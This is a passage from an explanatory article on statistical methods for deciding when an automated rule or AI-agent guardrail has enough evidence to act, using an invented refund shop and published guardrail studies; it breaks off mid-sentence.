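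The rule disagreed with the staff on 5% of requests but was wrong on an estimated 6.8%. If the manager had checked only the disagreements, the estimate would have been 3%. The audit found only two errors in 50 cases, so the estimate is imprecise, and a 95% interval for the rule's error rate would run from roughly 3.5% to 16%. The audit is still worth doing, because without it the shop would have no estimate of the errors the rule shares with the staff.

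By the same numbers, the staff's error rate was 5.8%, slightly lower than the rule's, counting their four mistakes and the 7.6 shared errors. Shared errors count equally against both, so this comparison depends only on the disagreements, of which the staff were right in six and the rule in four. Checking disagreements against the truth therefore shows which side was right more often in the log, but not how often either was wrong.

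This assumes that the manager knows better than the staff. A manager who trained them may have the same habits, and the audit would then miss the errors they share. The FDA therefore requires the reviewer to use a reference standard, meaning the best available way of establishing the truth, and gives little weight to a second opinion of the same quality. For refunds, it helps to check whether the goods were later returned, because that doesn't depend on the manager's opinion.

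### The outcome of the action not taken

The shop can see the outcome of only one decision for each request. If it refunds $32, it can find out whether the customer returns the goods and orders again, but not what the same customer would have done after a refusal. The log contains the results of the rule's proposed action for the 190 agreed requests, but it contains only the results of refusing for the other ten, which are the only cases in which the rule would have changed a decision.

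Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, describe a medical version of this problem. AI models may be able to detect structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram, a cheap and common test. Confirming the disease takes an echocardiogram, which costs about 20 times as much, so researchers know whether patients have the disease only if a doctor ordered one. A model could most help patients whose disease their doctor didn't suspect, but these patients have no echocardiogram results to check its predictions against. Good results on patients who had an echocardiogram may not hold for those who didn't, because the disease isn't equally common in the two groups.

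### Estimating outcomes from a log

Sometimes an analyst can estimate how a new way of deciding would have turned out by using a log of old decisions. This is called off-policy evaluation, where a "policy" is any method of choosing actions. The simplest method is the inverse-propensity estimator. The propensity $p_i$ is the probability that the baseline would take the action it took in case $i$. If $a_i$ is that action and $y_i$ its outcome, the estimated average outcome of rule $r$ over $n$ cases in scope is

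$$\hat V(r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\mathbf{1}[a_i = d_r]}{p_i}\, y_i.$$

The estimator uses only the cases in which the baseline did what the rule would have done. It weights each one by $1/p_i$, so actions the baseline rarely took count for more.

Suppose the shop wants to know how many customers would order again if it always gave refunds. In ten cases where its policy allows either a refund or an exchange, it chooses at random, giving a refund with probability 0.8 to regular customers and 0.4 to new ones.

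| Customers | Requests | Refunds | Ordered again after a refund | Weight of each refund | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 3.75 |
| New | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1/0.4 = 2.5 | 2.5 |

The estimate is $(3.75 + 2.5)/10 = 62.5\%$. A plain average over the six refunds gives 4/6, or 67%. That is too high because regular customers, who come back more often anyway, make up two thirds of the refunds but only half of the requests. The weights correct for this by counting each new customer who got a refund as two and a half new customers.

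Small propensities make the estimate unstable. If the baseline gives refunds to some group only 2% of the time, each refund in that group has a weight of 50, and one lucky outcome can change the estimate substantially. *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data* (Girard, Minn and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of dealing with this. The self-normalised estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$, which makes the estimate more stable but adds a small bias. The doubly robust estimator uses a model to predict the outcome of every case, then uses the weighted cases to correct the model's errors. With enough data, it gives the right answer if either the model or the propensities are right.

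Girard and colleagues wanted to choose better exercises for students using logs from tutoring software, one of which covered 100,000 students. They didn't know how likely the software had been to assign exercises of each difficulty, so they estimated these probabilities from the logs. They compared the results of different estimators and treated agreement among them as a sign of reliability. Their outcome measure rewarded students for solving hard exercises. As they acknowledge, this does not directly measure how much students learned, and no estimator can correct for an unsuitable outcome measure.

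Estimating propensities is riskier when the baseline is a person. For example, a staff member may refuse refunds to customers who send threatening messages, which the log may not include. Customers who got refunds would then differ from the others in a way that weights based on logged fields could not correct. Joshi and colleagues recommend off-policy evaluation and complain that medical developers rarely use it, but they also tell analysts to check how sensitive the result is to assumptions such as the log including everything that influenced the decision.

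### When the baseline never varies

The estimator fails completely if the baseline never takes the action in question, because then there are no cases to weight. If the staff always refuse refunds on personalised goods, the shop cannot learn from its logs what happens when it approves one. The cleanest solution is to randomise some decisions, as in the exchange example, but only where either choice is acceptable. That rules out randomising whether a guardrail lets confidential files be sent out.

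*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method for baselines that always make the same choice in the same situation, using cases near the boundary between two decisions. Suppose a program approves every refund request with a fraud score below 30. Customers who score 29 and 31 are probably much alike, but only those who score 29 get refunds, so comparing them gives an estimate of the refund's effect.

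The method depends on outcomes changing gradually with the score. To extend the result from customers with scores near 30 to all customers, an analyst must also assume that a refund has the same average effect at every score, which is a much stronger assumption. Without it, the estimate applies only near 30, which may be enough for a shop that wants to move the limit from 30 to 33.

One older remedy applies when the baseline changed over time or differs between people. An analyst can then treat that variation as a substitute for randomness. This works if a strict and a lenient staff member receive similar requests, but not if the strict one gets all the suspicious ones. The other older remedy is regression, which predicts the outcome of an action from the features of each case. Narita and colleagues warn that regression can be badly biased if the model is wrong, and that the danger is greatest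 when the baseline never varies, because the data then show each action in only some of the situations. In one of their simulations, their boundary method had a lower average squared error than a regression.

They also applied their method to Mercari, an online marketplace where one of the four researchers works. Mercari used a fixed formula to decide which customers got a coupon. The method predicted that giving coupons to more customers would raise revenue by more than the coupons cost. This prediction is a reason to test a wider offer, but it isn't a test result.

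### Tasks of many steps

The rule's proposal for one refund request does not affect whether the shop receives the next one. In a task with many steps, however, each action affects what happens next, so shadow mode covers only the situations that the baseline's actions lead to.

Suppose a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The rule proposes an immediate refund, but the staff member asks for a photograph, and the customer sends one. The rule's next logged proposal is then a response to a photograph that the rule would never have requested. The log doesn't show how the customer would have responded to a refund offer. The rule's proposals might match the staff's replies to every later message, and the rule might still do badly when it handles the conversation itself.

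Even a rule with high agreement at each step can end up in situations that the log doesn't cover. With 95% agreement per step, and if steps are independent, a rule would follow the baseline through an entire ten-step task only about 60% of the time. In the other 40%, it would at some point enter a situation outside the log. Its mistakes may then compound, because an agent that has made one mistake often faces decisions unlike any in its records.

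Inverse-propensity weights don't help much, because they multiply from step to step. If the baseline chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of ten steps, it matches the rule at every step in about one run in a thousand, and that run gets a weight of 1,024. Girard and colleagues avoid this multiplication by treating each exercise as a separate decision with an immediate reward. But their later rounds contain only the students who had kept going under the old software. They correct for the difference in estimated ability, but students who stay may also differ in other ways, such as motivation.

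*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on programs that learn to act from rewards, recommends several kinds of test before a new policy gets any control, including simulator tests and a replay in a digital twin, a detailed model of one particular real system. Shadow mode comes next. The existing controller stays in control during this stage and its actions shape the readings that the new policy receives, so shadow mode alone can't show where the new policy would have taken the system.

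A realistic simulator can show where a rule's own decisions lead. Girard and colleagues decided against using simulated students partly because policies that do well in simulation can fail with real students. A shop would have the same problem simulating angry customers. It may be easier to let the rule handle a single step in the conversation, such as the first reply, and leave the rest to a person.

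### Screening for harm and measuring benefit

The argument for using agreement as a safety screen is partly mathematical. Let $e_r$ and $e_b$ be the shares of cases in scope that the rule and the baseline get wrong. Where they agree, they are right or wrong together, so only disagreements can make the two error rates differ:

$$|e_r - e_b| \le 1 - A(r).$$

With 95% agreement, the refund rule can be at most five percentage points worse than the staff on the logged requests. That is reassuring if the shop is content with the staff's work, and the shop learns it quickly because it doesn't have to wait for outcomes. Low agreement is also useful, because it gives the shop a reason to stop and look for a cause before anyone is harmed. Joshi and colleagues value silent trials in medicine for this reason and cite the Toronto kidney model, although they think the researchers could have saved time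 by comparing the old and new patients before the trial.

The limit applies to the number of errors, not their severity. A wrong $5 refund counts the same as a wrong $49 refund, and for a guardrail, one leaked file could outweigh a thousand correct decisions. A developer should therefore read the worst disagreements individually, even when agreement is high.

The same inequality also shows why agreement is a poor measure of benefit. With 95% agreement, the rule can be at most five percentage points better than the staff. A rule that copied them perfectly would score 100% and improve no decision, while a rule that was much better than the staff would have to disagree with them often, so its score would be low. The FDA likewise says that poor agreement for a new diagnostic test can mean that the test is worse or that it is better, and that no statistical method can determine which from the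 agreement figures alone.

How much this matters depends on what the rule is for. The invented refund rule is supposed to make the same decisions as the staff with less work, so if agreement is high and the audit results are tolerable, the shop knows most of what it needs to know about the rule's decisions. But for a model that is supposed to find heart disease that doctors miss, Joshi and colleagues argue that the benefit is a causal question about whether patients do better when doctors use the model than when they don't. They recommend off-policy evaluation to select promising models and then trials, preferably randomised, to measure the effect on patients. Even for the refund rule, the shop can only guess from the log whether faster refunds would bring customers back. To find out, it would have to let the rule approve some requests and compare those customers with others who waited for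 the staff.

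## How much evidence should a rule have before it acts?

The invented shop has to decide how many logged cases are enough before it lets its refund rule approve anything. A rule that matched the staff on its only case has the same 100% agreement as a rule that matched them on all 200, so the activation threshold has to depend on the number of cases as well as the agreement percentage. VEPA, the guardrail that Nguyen and colleagues built, accounts for both with a standard statistical method that works for any rule with counts of support and contradiction.

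### From two counts to a range of error rates

Let $q$ be the rule's error rate, meaning the share of cases in its scope that it gets wrong in the long run. Nobody knows $q$, but some values fit the log better than others. If the rule errs on each case with probability $q$, independently of the other cases, then the probability of a log with $s$ supports and $c$ contradictions, in the order in which they came, is

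$$q^c(1-q)^s.$$

The invented day's log, with 19 supports and one contradiction, has a probability of 0.019 if the error rate is 5% and 0.00034 if it is 30%. It is therefore about 55 times more probable under the lower rate.

To get probabilities for $q$ itself, the developer needs a starting assumption, called a prior. Nguyen and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible before any cases arrive. Multiplying the prior by the formula above, and scaling the result so that the total probability is 1, gives the posterior, which describes how plausible each error rate is after the log:

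$$q \mid s,c \;\sim\; \mathrm{Beta}(1+c,\;1+s), \qquad p(q \mid s,c) = \frac{(s+c+1)!}{s!\,c!}\;q^c(1-q)^s.$$

With few cases this curve is wide, and it narrows as cases accumulate.

The developer then chooses two numbers. One is the tolerated error rate $\tau$. The other is $\delta$, the acceptable probability that the true error rate is above $\tau$. The rule may act only if

$$\Pr(q > \tau \mid s,c) \le \delta.$$

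This is the same as requiring the posterior's $(1-\delta)$ quantile to be at most $\tau$. If $\delta$ is 0.5, that quantile is the median. If $\delta$ is 0.05, a rule that passes has an error rate of at most $\tau$ with 95% credibility.

For a rule without contradictions, the area under the curve above $\tau$ is simply $(1-\tau)^{s+1}$. With $\tau$ at 5%, this is 0.513 after 12 supports and 0.488 after 13, so 13 is the smallest number that passes at the median. For 95% credibility the area has to fall to 0.05, which takes 58 supports. One contradiction adds a second term:

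$$\Pr(q>\tau) = (1-\tau)^{s+2} + (s+2)\,\tau\,(1-\tau)^{s+1}.$$

This is 0.504 after 31 supports and 0.488 after 32. The same calculation for two contradictions completes the table, which shows the supports a rule needs when the tolerated error is 5%:

| Contradictions | Supports needed at the median | Supports needed at 95% credibility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 58 |
| 1 | 32 | 91 |
| 2 | 51 | 121 |

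At the median, a rule needs 19 more supporting cases for each contradiction, because a rule with a 5% error rate gets about 19 cases right for each one it gets wrong.

### How lenient is the median?

VEPA's own settings require the posterior median of a rule's error rate to be at most 5%, which is more lenient than "at most 5% error" suggests. For a rule with exactly 13 clean cases, the posterior probability is still 49% that the true error rate is above 5%, and 5% that it is above 19%. The posterior mean is 6.7%. Nguyen and colleagues say that they chose the median so that rules could become active on sparse feedback, and that it isn't a conservative limit.

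A developer can also judge a threshold by working out how often rules of known quality would pass it. A rule with a true error rate of 10% gets 13 cases in a row right about a quarter of the time ($0.9^{13} = 0.25$). The chance of a clean run is as follows:

| True error rate | 13 clean cases in a row | 58 clean cases in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88% | 56% |
| 5% | 51% | 5% |
| 10% | 25% | 0.2% |
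| 20% | 5% | almost 0 |

The stricter gate would stop nearly every rule with a 10% error rate at this point, but it would also hold back 44% of rules with a 1% error rate. Those better rules can still pass later, with 91 supports and one contradiction. That would take less than two more days in the invented shop, which has 20 cases a day, but nearly three more years for a rule that fires once a month.

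The number of clean cases a rule needs also depends on the prior, which VEPA's gate lets the developer change. The uniform prior counts as one imaginary success and one imaginary error. A developer whose earlier rules mostly turned out well might start instead from Beta(1, 9), which has an average error rate of 10%. This adds eight imaginary clean cases and cuts the requirement at the median from 13 to five. The reduction is reasonable if the developer has kept records of how earlier rules performed, but without such records there is no evidence for the eight added cases.

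### What two successes earn elsewhere

Other systems give far more credit for the same evidence. PEAM, the phone system, activates a new rule after two consecutive matches with the owner's choices. This is a weak filter because a rule can be tested again after each mismatch. A rule that is right with probability $p$ needs an average of $(1+p)/p^2$ cases to get two matches in a row, so one that is right only half the time needs an average of six. The only other obstacle is that the rule's confidence score might fall far enough in the meantime to make the rule invalid.

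Acting after two matches may still be sensible on a phone. According to the appendix by Wan and colleagues, the owner has to accept each proposed switch and can undo a bad network setting with a tap. Two matches would be too little evidence to let an agent send money.

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Compiled Memory*, describe an agent that turns lessons from past tasks into lines of its own instructions. One lesson, for reading contracts, is to extract only the name of the jurisdiction and stop before the clause about where disputes are heard. Each lesson has a confidence score $k$ that starts at 0.5 and changes with every later observation:

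$$k \leftarrow \begin{cases} 1 - 0.3\,(1-k) & \text{if the observation supports the lesson,} \\ 0.7\,k & \text{if it contradicts the lesson.} \end{cases}$$

A lesson can go into the instructions after one supporting observation, which raises its score to the required minimum of 0.85. A second observation raises the score to 0.955.

The formula does not make a score of 0.955 equal to a 95.5% chance of being right. If supporting and contradicting observations alternate, the score goes from 0.85 to 0.595, 0.879, 0.615 and then 0.884. A lesson that is wrong every second time would therefore qualify again after each success. Rhodes and Kang have other safeguards. A language model checks each new lesson, a program looks for keywords shared with the task it came from, and a large drop in the score flags the lesson for review.

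The reliability score in *From Memory to Skills* has a clearer meaning. After a skill goes into use, the system calculates

$$\eta = \frac{\text{successes}+1}{\text{uses}+2},$$

which gives 0.75 after two successes in two uses. This is exactly the average accuracy under the Beta model with a uniform prior. But an average doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. A skill with 149 successes in 198 uses also scores 0.75. The developer knows fairly well that this second skill fails about a quarter of the time, and knows very little about the first.

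A lower limit on estimated accuracy distinguishes a rule with two successes from the skill with 198 uses. Under the Beta model, there is a 5% chance that the rule's accuracy is below 0.37, and a 5% chance that the skill's is below about 0.70. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) uses this lower limit in a guardrail whose lessons are in ordinary language. It requires the limit to reach 0.55, which takes five supporting cases and no contrary ones.

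| System | Measure | After two successes and no failures | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | matches in a row | 2 | active, but the owner confirms each switch |
| Rhodes and Kang | confidence score | 0.955 | can enter the agent's instructions |
| *From Memory to Skills* | average accuracy | 0.75 | a higher score favours active use over probation |
| Kim and colleagues | 5% lower limit on accuracy | 0.37 | not used yet |
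| Nguyen and colleagues | median error rate | 21% | not active yet |

The numbers in the third column are on different scales, so a developer can't reuse one system's cut-off in another. With a cut-off of 0.75, a skill would pass after two successes if the system uses the average, but would need ten if it uses the 5% lower limit.

### The refund rule at the gate

The invented refund log has 200 cases in scope, with 190 supports and ten contradictions. The posterior for the rule's error rate is Beta(11, 191), with a median of about 5.3%, so the rule narrowly fails VEPA's gate. With ten contradictions, it would need slightly more than 200 supports to pass.

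The result depends on which cases are labelled contradictions. If only the six real exceptions from the manager's review count, the median is about 3.3%, and the rule passes on the median. It would still fail at 95% credibility, because the 95% quantile is about 5.8%. To pass at that level with six contradictions, it would need 227 supports, and it has 194.

Those six leave out the errors that the rule shares with the staff, which the manager's audit put at about 7.6. Adding them gives 13.6 errors, and the rule fails again:

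| Labels | Errors in 200 cases | Median error rate | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The staff's decisions | 10 | 5.3% | 8.3% |
| After review of the disagreements | 6 | 3.3% | 5.8% |
| With the estimated shared errors | 13.6 | 7.1% | 10.4% |

The last row also understates the uncertainty, because it treats the 13.6 errors as a count when they were estimated from two errors in a sample of 50. A gate can't correct for this, because it calculates the uncertainty in the error rate by assuming the labels are right. The shop should therefore settle how it labels cases before it chooses between the median and 95%. Otherwise it could choose whichever labels let the rule through.

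Narrowing a rule's condition is sometimes a better way to pass than waiting for more cases. Suppose five of the six exceptions were personalised goods, and the staff approved no personalised goods in the log. If the shop adds "not personalised" to the condition, a recount using the reviewed labels gives 194 supports and one contradiction, and the 95% quantile falls to about 2.4%. The old rule would have needed another 33 supports with no contradictions to pass. The new figure is provisional because the shop found the exception in the same cases it used for the recount.

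### How VEPA performed

VEPA uses language models to read events and write rules, but active rules make decisions without them. A small model first fills in a form for each event, with fields such as the sensitivity of the data and whether the recipient is inside the organisation. It enters "unknown" where the record lacks the information. After each round of feedback, a larger model proposes up to 30 sets of edits to the rules. A program rejects any set that produces an invalid or conflicting rule. It gives each remaining set two scores, one for repairing past failures and one for preserving decisions that were already right, then picks the set whose lower score is highest. Only the resulting rules that pass the evidence gate can act. If no active rule covers an event, VEPA abstains.

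Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA on 3,293 recorded events from three benchmarks of agent safety and security. In each round, VEPA judged new events before receiving any feedback on them. By the last round, active rules covered about 80% to 89% of events, depending on the benchmark. On the covered events, VEPA's F1 was 0.81 on one benchmark, 0.02 above the best competing method, and 0.76 on another, 0.09 above the best competing method. On a mixture of all three benchmarks, VEPA reached 0.86, compared with 0.80 for LiSA and 0.78 for AGrail, a guardrail that keeps a safety checklist in ordinary language.

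These comparisons favour VEPA somewhat, because they include only events on which its own rules had enough evidence to act. In a fairer test, a language model decided the remaining events, and the combined system still did best. Its updates also caused fewer new errors, with 3.8% of the decisions that all methods had initially got right becoming wrong, compared with 8.5% for LiSA.

These results are for the whole system. The gate contributed 0.03 of F1, compared with 0.13 for the formal checks. Replacing the search for edits with a simpler one lowered F1 by 0.04. A developer with time to build only one safeguard should probably build the check for conflicts.

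The 0.03 may understate the gate's practical value, however, because the test scored every abstention as an error. In the invented shop, an abstention only means that a staff member reads the request. The gate's value also depends on label quality. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, removing the gate barely changed F1 when all labels were right, but lowered it from 0.917 to 0.854 when a fifth of the reported labels were wrong. A gate based on plain accuracy, which gives a rule with one success a perfect score, reached only 0.883.

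Nguyen and colleagues ran all their experiments with the 5% median setting, so their results can't show whether requiring 13 clean cases is better than requiring five or 58. They also shuffled the events before dividing them into rounds, so early evidence was as relevant as late evidence, which may not be true in a shop.

### Harms too rare to count

A 5% error rate may be acceptable for small refunds, but some errors are so serious that even one in 10,000 is too many. A log with no such errors is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Suppose a harm occurs with probability $p$ in each case. The chance of seeing none in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with a clean log, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

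$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, after 200 cases without a serious error, the shop can be 95% confident that the serious error rate is below 1.5%, or one in 67. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 cases in a row without one. At 20 cases a day, that would take slightly more than four years.

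The number 3 comes from the choice of 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a commentary on small medical trials, recommends a formula that also works for other confidence levels. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, and the shop would need about 46,000 cases. The Beta gate gives almost the same answers because its condition for a rule without contradictions, $(1-\tau)^{s+1} \le \delta$, has the same form, with one extra case from the prior.

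Drug researchers use the rule of three when nobody in a trial has had a side effect they are worried about. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, notes that the rule also works for subgroups such as age groups. Only the cases in the subgroup count, so if 40 of the shop's 200 clean cases were electronics, the limit for electronics would be 7.5%, five times the limit for the whole log. The same guide warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The limit is the highest plausible rate given the data, not an estimate of the actual rate, so a new refund rule with a limit of 1.5% might never cause the harm.

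Zero observed harms also count as evidence of safety only if somebody would have noticed a harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends accepting a claim that no harm occurred only after asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. The staff's approvals in the refund log would be poor evidence about organised fraud if nobody at the shop checked for it.

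If a harm sometimes occurs without the rule, the test should compare how often it occurs with and without the rule, rather than expect a clean log. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller and possible liver damage. If none of the 1,250 patients had developed liver problems, the rule of three would have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases in a group like this one, so they added a comparison group of patients who had not received the drug. Similarly, if the shop's staff occasionally refund a fraudster, the shop should check whether the rule does so more often than they do.

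### Setting the tolerance by cost

The rule of three makes it clear that one tolerance can't suit every rule. A developer can work out a reasonable one from what the errors cost. Let $w$ be the cost of having a person decide a case and $L$ the average loss from a wrong decision. If the baseline's error rate is $e_b$, then letting the rule decide is cheaper on average when $qL < e_bL + w$, which means

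$$q - e_b < \frac{w}{L}.$$

The left side is the rule's extra error compared with the staff. If it costs the invented shop $1 to have someone read a request, and an average of $30 for each wrong refund or wrong refusal, the shop can accept up to 3.3 percentage points of extra error. In the log, the staff were right in six disagreements and the rule in four, so the rule made two more errors in 200 cases, or one percentage point. That is well within the limit, but with only ten disagreements, the true difference could plausibly be as high as 3.6 points, so the shop can't yet be 95% confident that the rule saves money.

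$L$ is lower when errors can be undone. If the shop could recover two thirds of the money from wrong refunds, the average loss would fall to $10 and the extra error it can tolerate would rise to ten points. A shop that can't test its rule for longer could therefore make errors easier to undo, for example by holding each payment for a day.

At the other extreme, suppose an agent decides whether files may leave a company, and a wrong release costs $100,000 on average. If a person can check a file for $1, the developer can tolerate at most one extra error in 100,000 files. By the rule of three, it would take 300,000 cases without an error to show that the rule stays within this limit. At 20 cases a day, that is 41 years. A few hundred cases are not enough, so the developer should keep a person in charge of the dangerous cases, however well the rule has done.

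The formula assumes that losses simply add up. That is roughly true for $30 refunds, since a shop can absorb a few of them. The assumption fails for an error that could bankrupt the company or injure someone, because savings on other cases don't make up for that.

### Permissions and refusals

LiSA, like VEPA, lets the developer require more evidence for rules that allow something than for rules that refuse it. If the developer requires 95% credibility that the error rate is at most 1%, a permission rule with no contradictions needs 298 supports, compared with 13 for a refusal rule under VEPA's normal settings.

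The case for this is that a wrong permission often can't be undone. A company can release a blocked file an hour later, but it can't get a leaked one back. Wrong permissions are also harder to notice, as with refunds that customers shouldn't have received.

Neither system's experiments have shown that different thresholds work better, because both used identical thresholds. Kim and colleagues explain that most surviving lessons in their simulations soon reached high confidence, so changing the thresholds over five to ten simulated days revealed little.

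Refusal rules also shouldn't be too easy to activate, because a log never contains the outcome of the action not taken. It will therefore hold little evidence against a bad refusal rule, whereas an approval rule at least leaves results that the shop can check. If customers give up without complaining, a refusal rule that passed after 13 cases might remain in force for a long time. Refusing isn't always the safer action, either. If an agent handles prescription renewals, a wrong refusal could leave a patient without medicine. The threshold should be stricter for rules whose errors are harder to notice and repair, which for guardrails will usually be the rules that permit an action.

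### Days as well as cases

At 20 cases a day, the invented refund rule could collect 13 supports on its first day and 58 within three days. The Beta model would wrongly treat these as independent cases from the conditions in which the rule will later work. One staff member may have decided most of them, and a single sale or faulty product may have caused a third of the requests.

A standard correction shows how much this can matter. If a log contains $m$ cases from each day and the correlation between the errors of two cases from the same day is $\rho$, then $n$ cases are worth roughly

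$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 20 cases a day and a correlation of only 0.1, the shop's 200 cases are worth about 69. Adding more cases from the same ten days would help very little, but adding more days would help a lot.

A short test can also miss an unusual event. If a wave of fraudulent requests starts on one day in 30 on average, the chance that ten days contain none is 71%. The rule of three applies to days too, so a test needs about 90 days, three times the average interval, to have a 95% chance of including such a day. Predictable events are easier to plan for, because a test of four full weeks covers every weekday four times and the shop can choose dates that include the end of a month.

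This is why *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how long a study followed its patients as well as how many there were. The agent systems don't require evidence to span a minimum number of days. *From Memory to Skills* comes closest, because it turns a pattern into a general procedure only when the evidence comes from a minimum number of separate episodes, each usually one task for a user. That prevents one long task from supplying all the evidence, but ten episodes can still happen in one afternoon.

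For the refund rule, a reasonable activation threshold might be 95% credibility that the error rate is at most 5%, at least 28 days in shadow mode, and another 30 days for the last customers to return their goods. The 28 days would produce about 560 cases, far more than the 58 needed if the rule makes no errors, so the earliest this rule could act would depend on the waiting periods rather than the number of cases. A rule that fires once a month would take almost five years to reach 58 cases, so the developer would have to accept more uncertainty about it or leave the decisions to a person.

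## Why can a rule pass its test and still be wrong?

The activation threshold for the refund rule works as intended only if the shop tests one rule, once, on cases that are new to the rule, independent of each other and correctly labelled. In practice, an agent may write many rules from a log and later test them on the same log, and its software may check them again after every case.

### Testing a rule on the cases that suggested it

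Suppose the invented shop's assistant searches the log, finds that the staff approved all 13 refund requests for gift-wrapped orders, and writes a rule to approve such requests. If the shop tests the rule on the whole log, it gets 13 supports and no contradictions, which is just enough to pass VEPA's gate at its usual settings. But the rule was bound to pass, since the assistant chose the condition because those 13 decisions agreed. If the staff had refused one of the requests, the assistant would have written a different rule.

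The same thing can happen in VEPA. The language model proposes rules to fix examples that the current rules got wrong or left undecided, and VEPA scores each new or rewritten rule on every labelled event in its scope, including those examples. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this can make a rule's counts look better than its future performance. The F1 scores they report for the whole system don't have this problem, because VEPA decided each event before receiving its label, but the estimated error rates of individual rules may be too low.

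The effect can be large when there are few cases. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scores better on a small set of test questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on unseen questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

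To avoid this, the shop can count only cases that arrive after it has fixed the rule's wording. The timestamps and version numbers in the shadow log make this easy. This would delay the refund rule by only a few days, but the gift-wrap rule, with perhaps two requests a week, would need more than six months to reach 58 new cases.

Alternatively, the shop can hide part of the log from the assistant and test new rules on that part. Nguyen and colleagues suggest both methods for stricter deployments, though they expect rules to become active more slowly and cover fewer events. If the assistant rewrites a rule because it failed on hidden cases, those cases become less useful for testing the new version because they helped shape it. The refund rule with "not personalised" added to its condition needs new cases for the same reason.

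### Fifty-eight cases from one customer

Even new cases can be weak evidence if they all come from one customer or one day. If the staff approved 58 requests from a regular customer they trusted, those approvals would show little about other customers.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, require evidence from different sources. Their agent learns how its environment responds to actions, mostly in text-based games. It might learn, for example, that an object cools in a fridge only if the agent is holding it and standing at the open fridge. Each such claim starts as a hypothesis $H$, which can prompt an experiment but can't yet guide the agent's plans. The hypothesis becomes a validated rule only when

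$$N_{\text{ep}} \ge \tau_{\text{ep}}, \qquad N_{\text{bind}} \ge \tau_{\text{bind}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad N_{\text{test}} \ge \tau_{\text{test}}.$$

Here $N_{\text{ep}}$ is the number of distinct episodes among the supporting observations, where an episode is one attempt at a task. $N_{\text{bind}}$ is the number of distinct bindings, meaning the particular objects the claim was about, and $N_{\text{test}}$ is the number of independent tests. Each $\tau$ is a threshold. According to the paper's appendix, a rule the agent will reuse in later episodes needs support from at least two bindings in at least two episodes, and at least one supporting observation must be independent of any decision that the hypothesis influenced.

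The event that suggested a hypothesis is never enough on its own to give it authority. In one published example, the agent formed the fridge rule while cooling bread in episode 74, confirmed it with lettuce in episode 76, and used it on a mug in task 79. The example lists only one later confirmation, so the bread seems to count as one of the two required objects.

Several counting rules prevent an agent from inflating these numbers:

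- All measurements from one experimental design count as a single test.
- If every competing explanation predicted the same result, that result supports none of them.
- An unclear result counts neither for nor against a hypothesis.
- When a validated rule changes what the agent does and the action succeeds, the system records the success but doesn't count it as new independent support.

The last of these matters once the refund rule is active, because every refund the assistant approves by itself will match the rule. Counting those approvals as support would make the rule look better the more it was used.

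On a set of household tasks, the agent with Claude Haiku 4.5 as its language model succeeded 66.4% of the time, compared with 42.5% for a version in which learned rules could not guide predictions or plans. This large gain comes from the whole system. Wang and colleagues fixed the thresholds before running the benchmarks and never tuned them on the results, so the comparison can't show whether a threshold of two episodes is better than one or five.

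Two supports may well be enough in a game with fixed rules, where the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Staff decisions vary more. A refund rule that is right only half the time would often match the staff's decisions for two customers on different days. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that environments with chance effects need statistical tests instead of these simple counts.

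The shop could combine the two approaches by counting customers instead of requests in the Beta gate. If the 58 clean cases came from only ten customers, the rule would have ten supports. The posterior probability that its error rate is above 5% would be 57%, so it would fail even the lenient median setting. Counting customers is somewhat too strict, because several requests from one customer contain more information than one request. But it errs on the safer side, and the calculation is simple.

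### Two hundred candidates

A rule with a 10% error rate has about a 25% chance of handling 13 cases in a row without an error. If an assistant proposes 200 such rules, about 51 will pass that test ($200 \times 0.9^{13}$), even if the shop tests each one on new, independent cases. If the shop requires 58 error-free cases instead, the expected number falls to 0.44, but there is still a 36% chance that at least one rule passes.

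Testing 200 candidates is realistic, since VEPA tries up to 30 sets of edits per round and each set can contain several rules. Many of these rules will be variations on one idea, so their results won't be independent, but the more candidates a system tries, the more likely it is that some will pass by luck.

How much this matters depends on how many of the rules are good. Suppose half of the 200 rules have a 10% error rate and half have a 1% error rate. If a rule must handle 13 cases without an error to pass, about 25 of the worse rules and 88 of the better ones would pass, so more than a fifth of the active rules would be bad. If it must handle 58, about 56 of the better rules and almost none of the worse ones would pass.

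A stricter approach limits the risk of accepting even one bad rule and divides that limit among the candidates. With a total risk of 5% and 200 candidates, each gets 0.025%. In the Beta gate, this lowers $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.00025 and raises the requirement from 58 clean cases to 161, which adds about five days at 20 cases a day. But a rule with a 1% error rate would have only a 20% chance of 161 clean cases in a row, so most good rules would have to wait longer.

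This calculation requires knowing the number of candidates in advance, which a system that keeps learning can't know. It can instead give each new candidate a smaller share of the total risk, such that the shares never add up to more than 5%. For example, candidate number $k$ could receive

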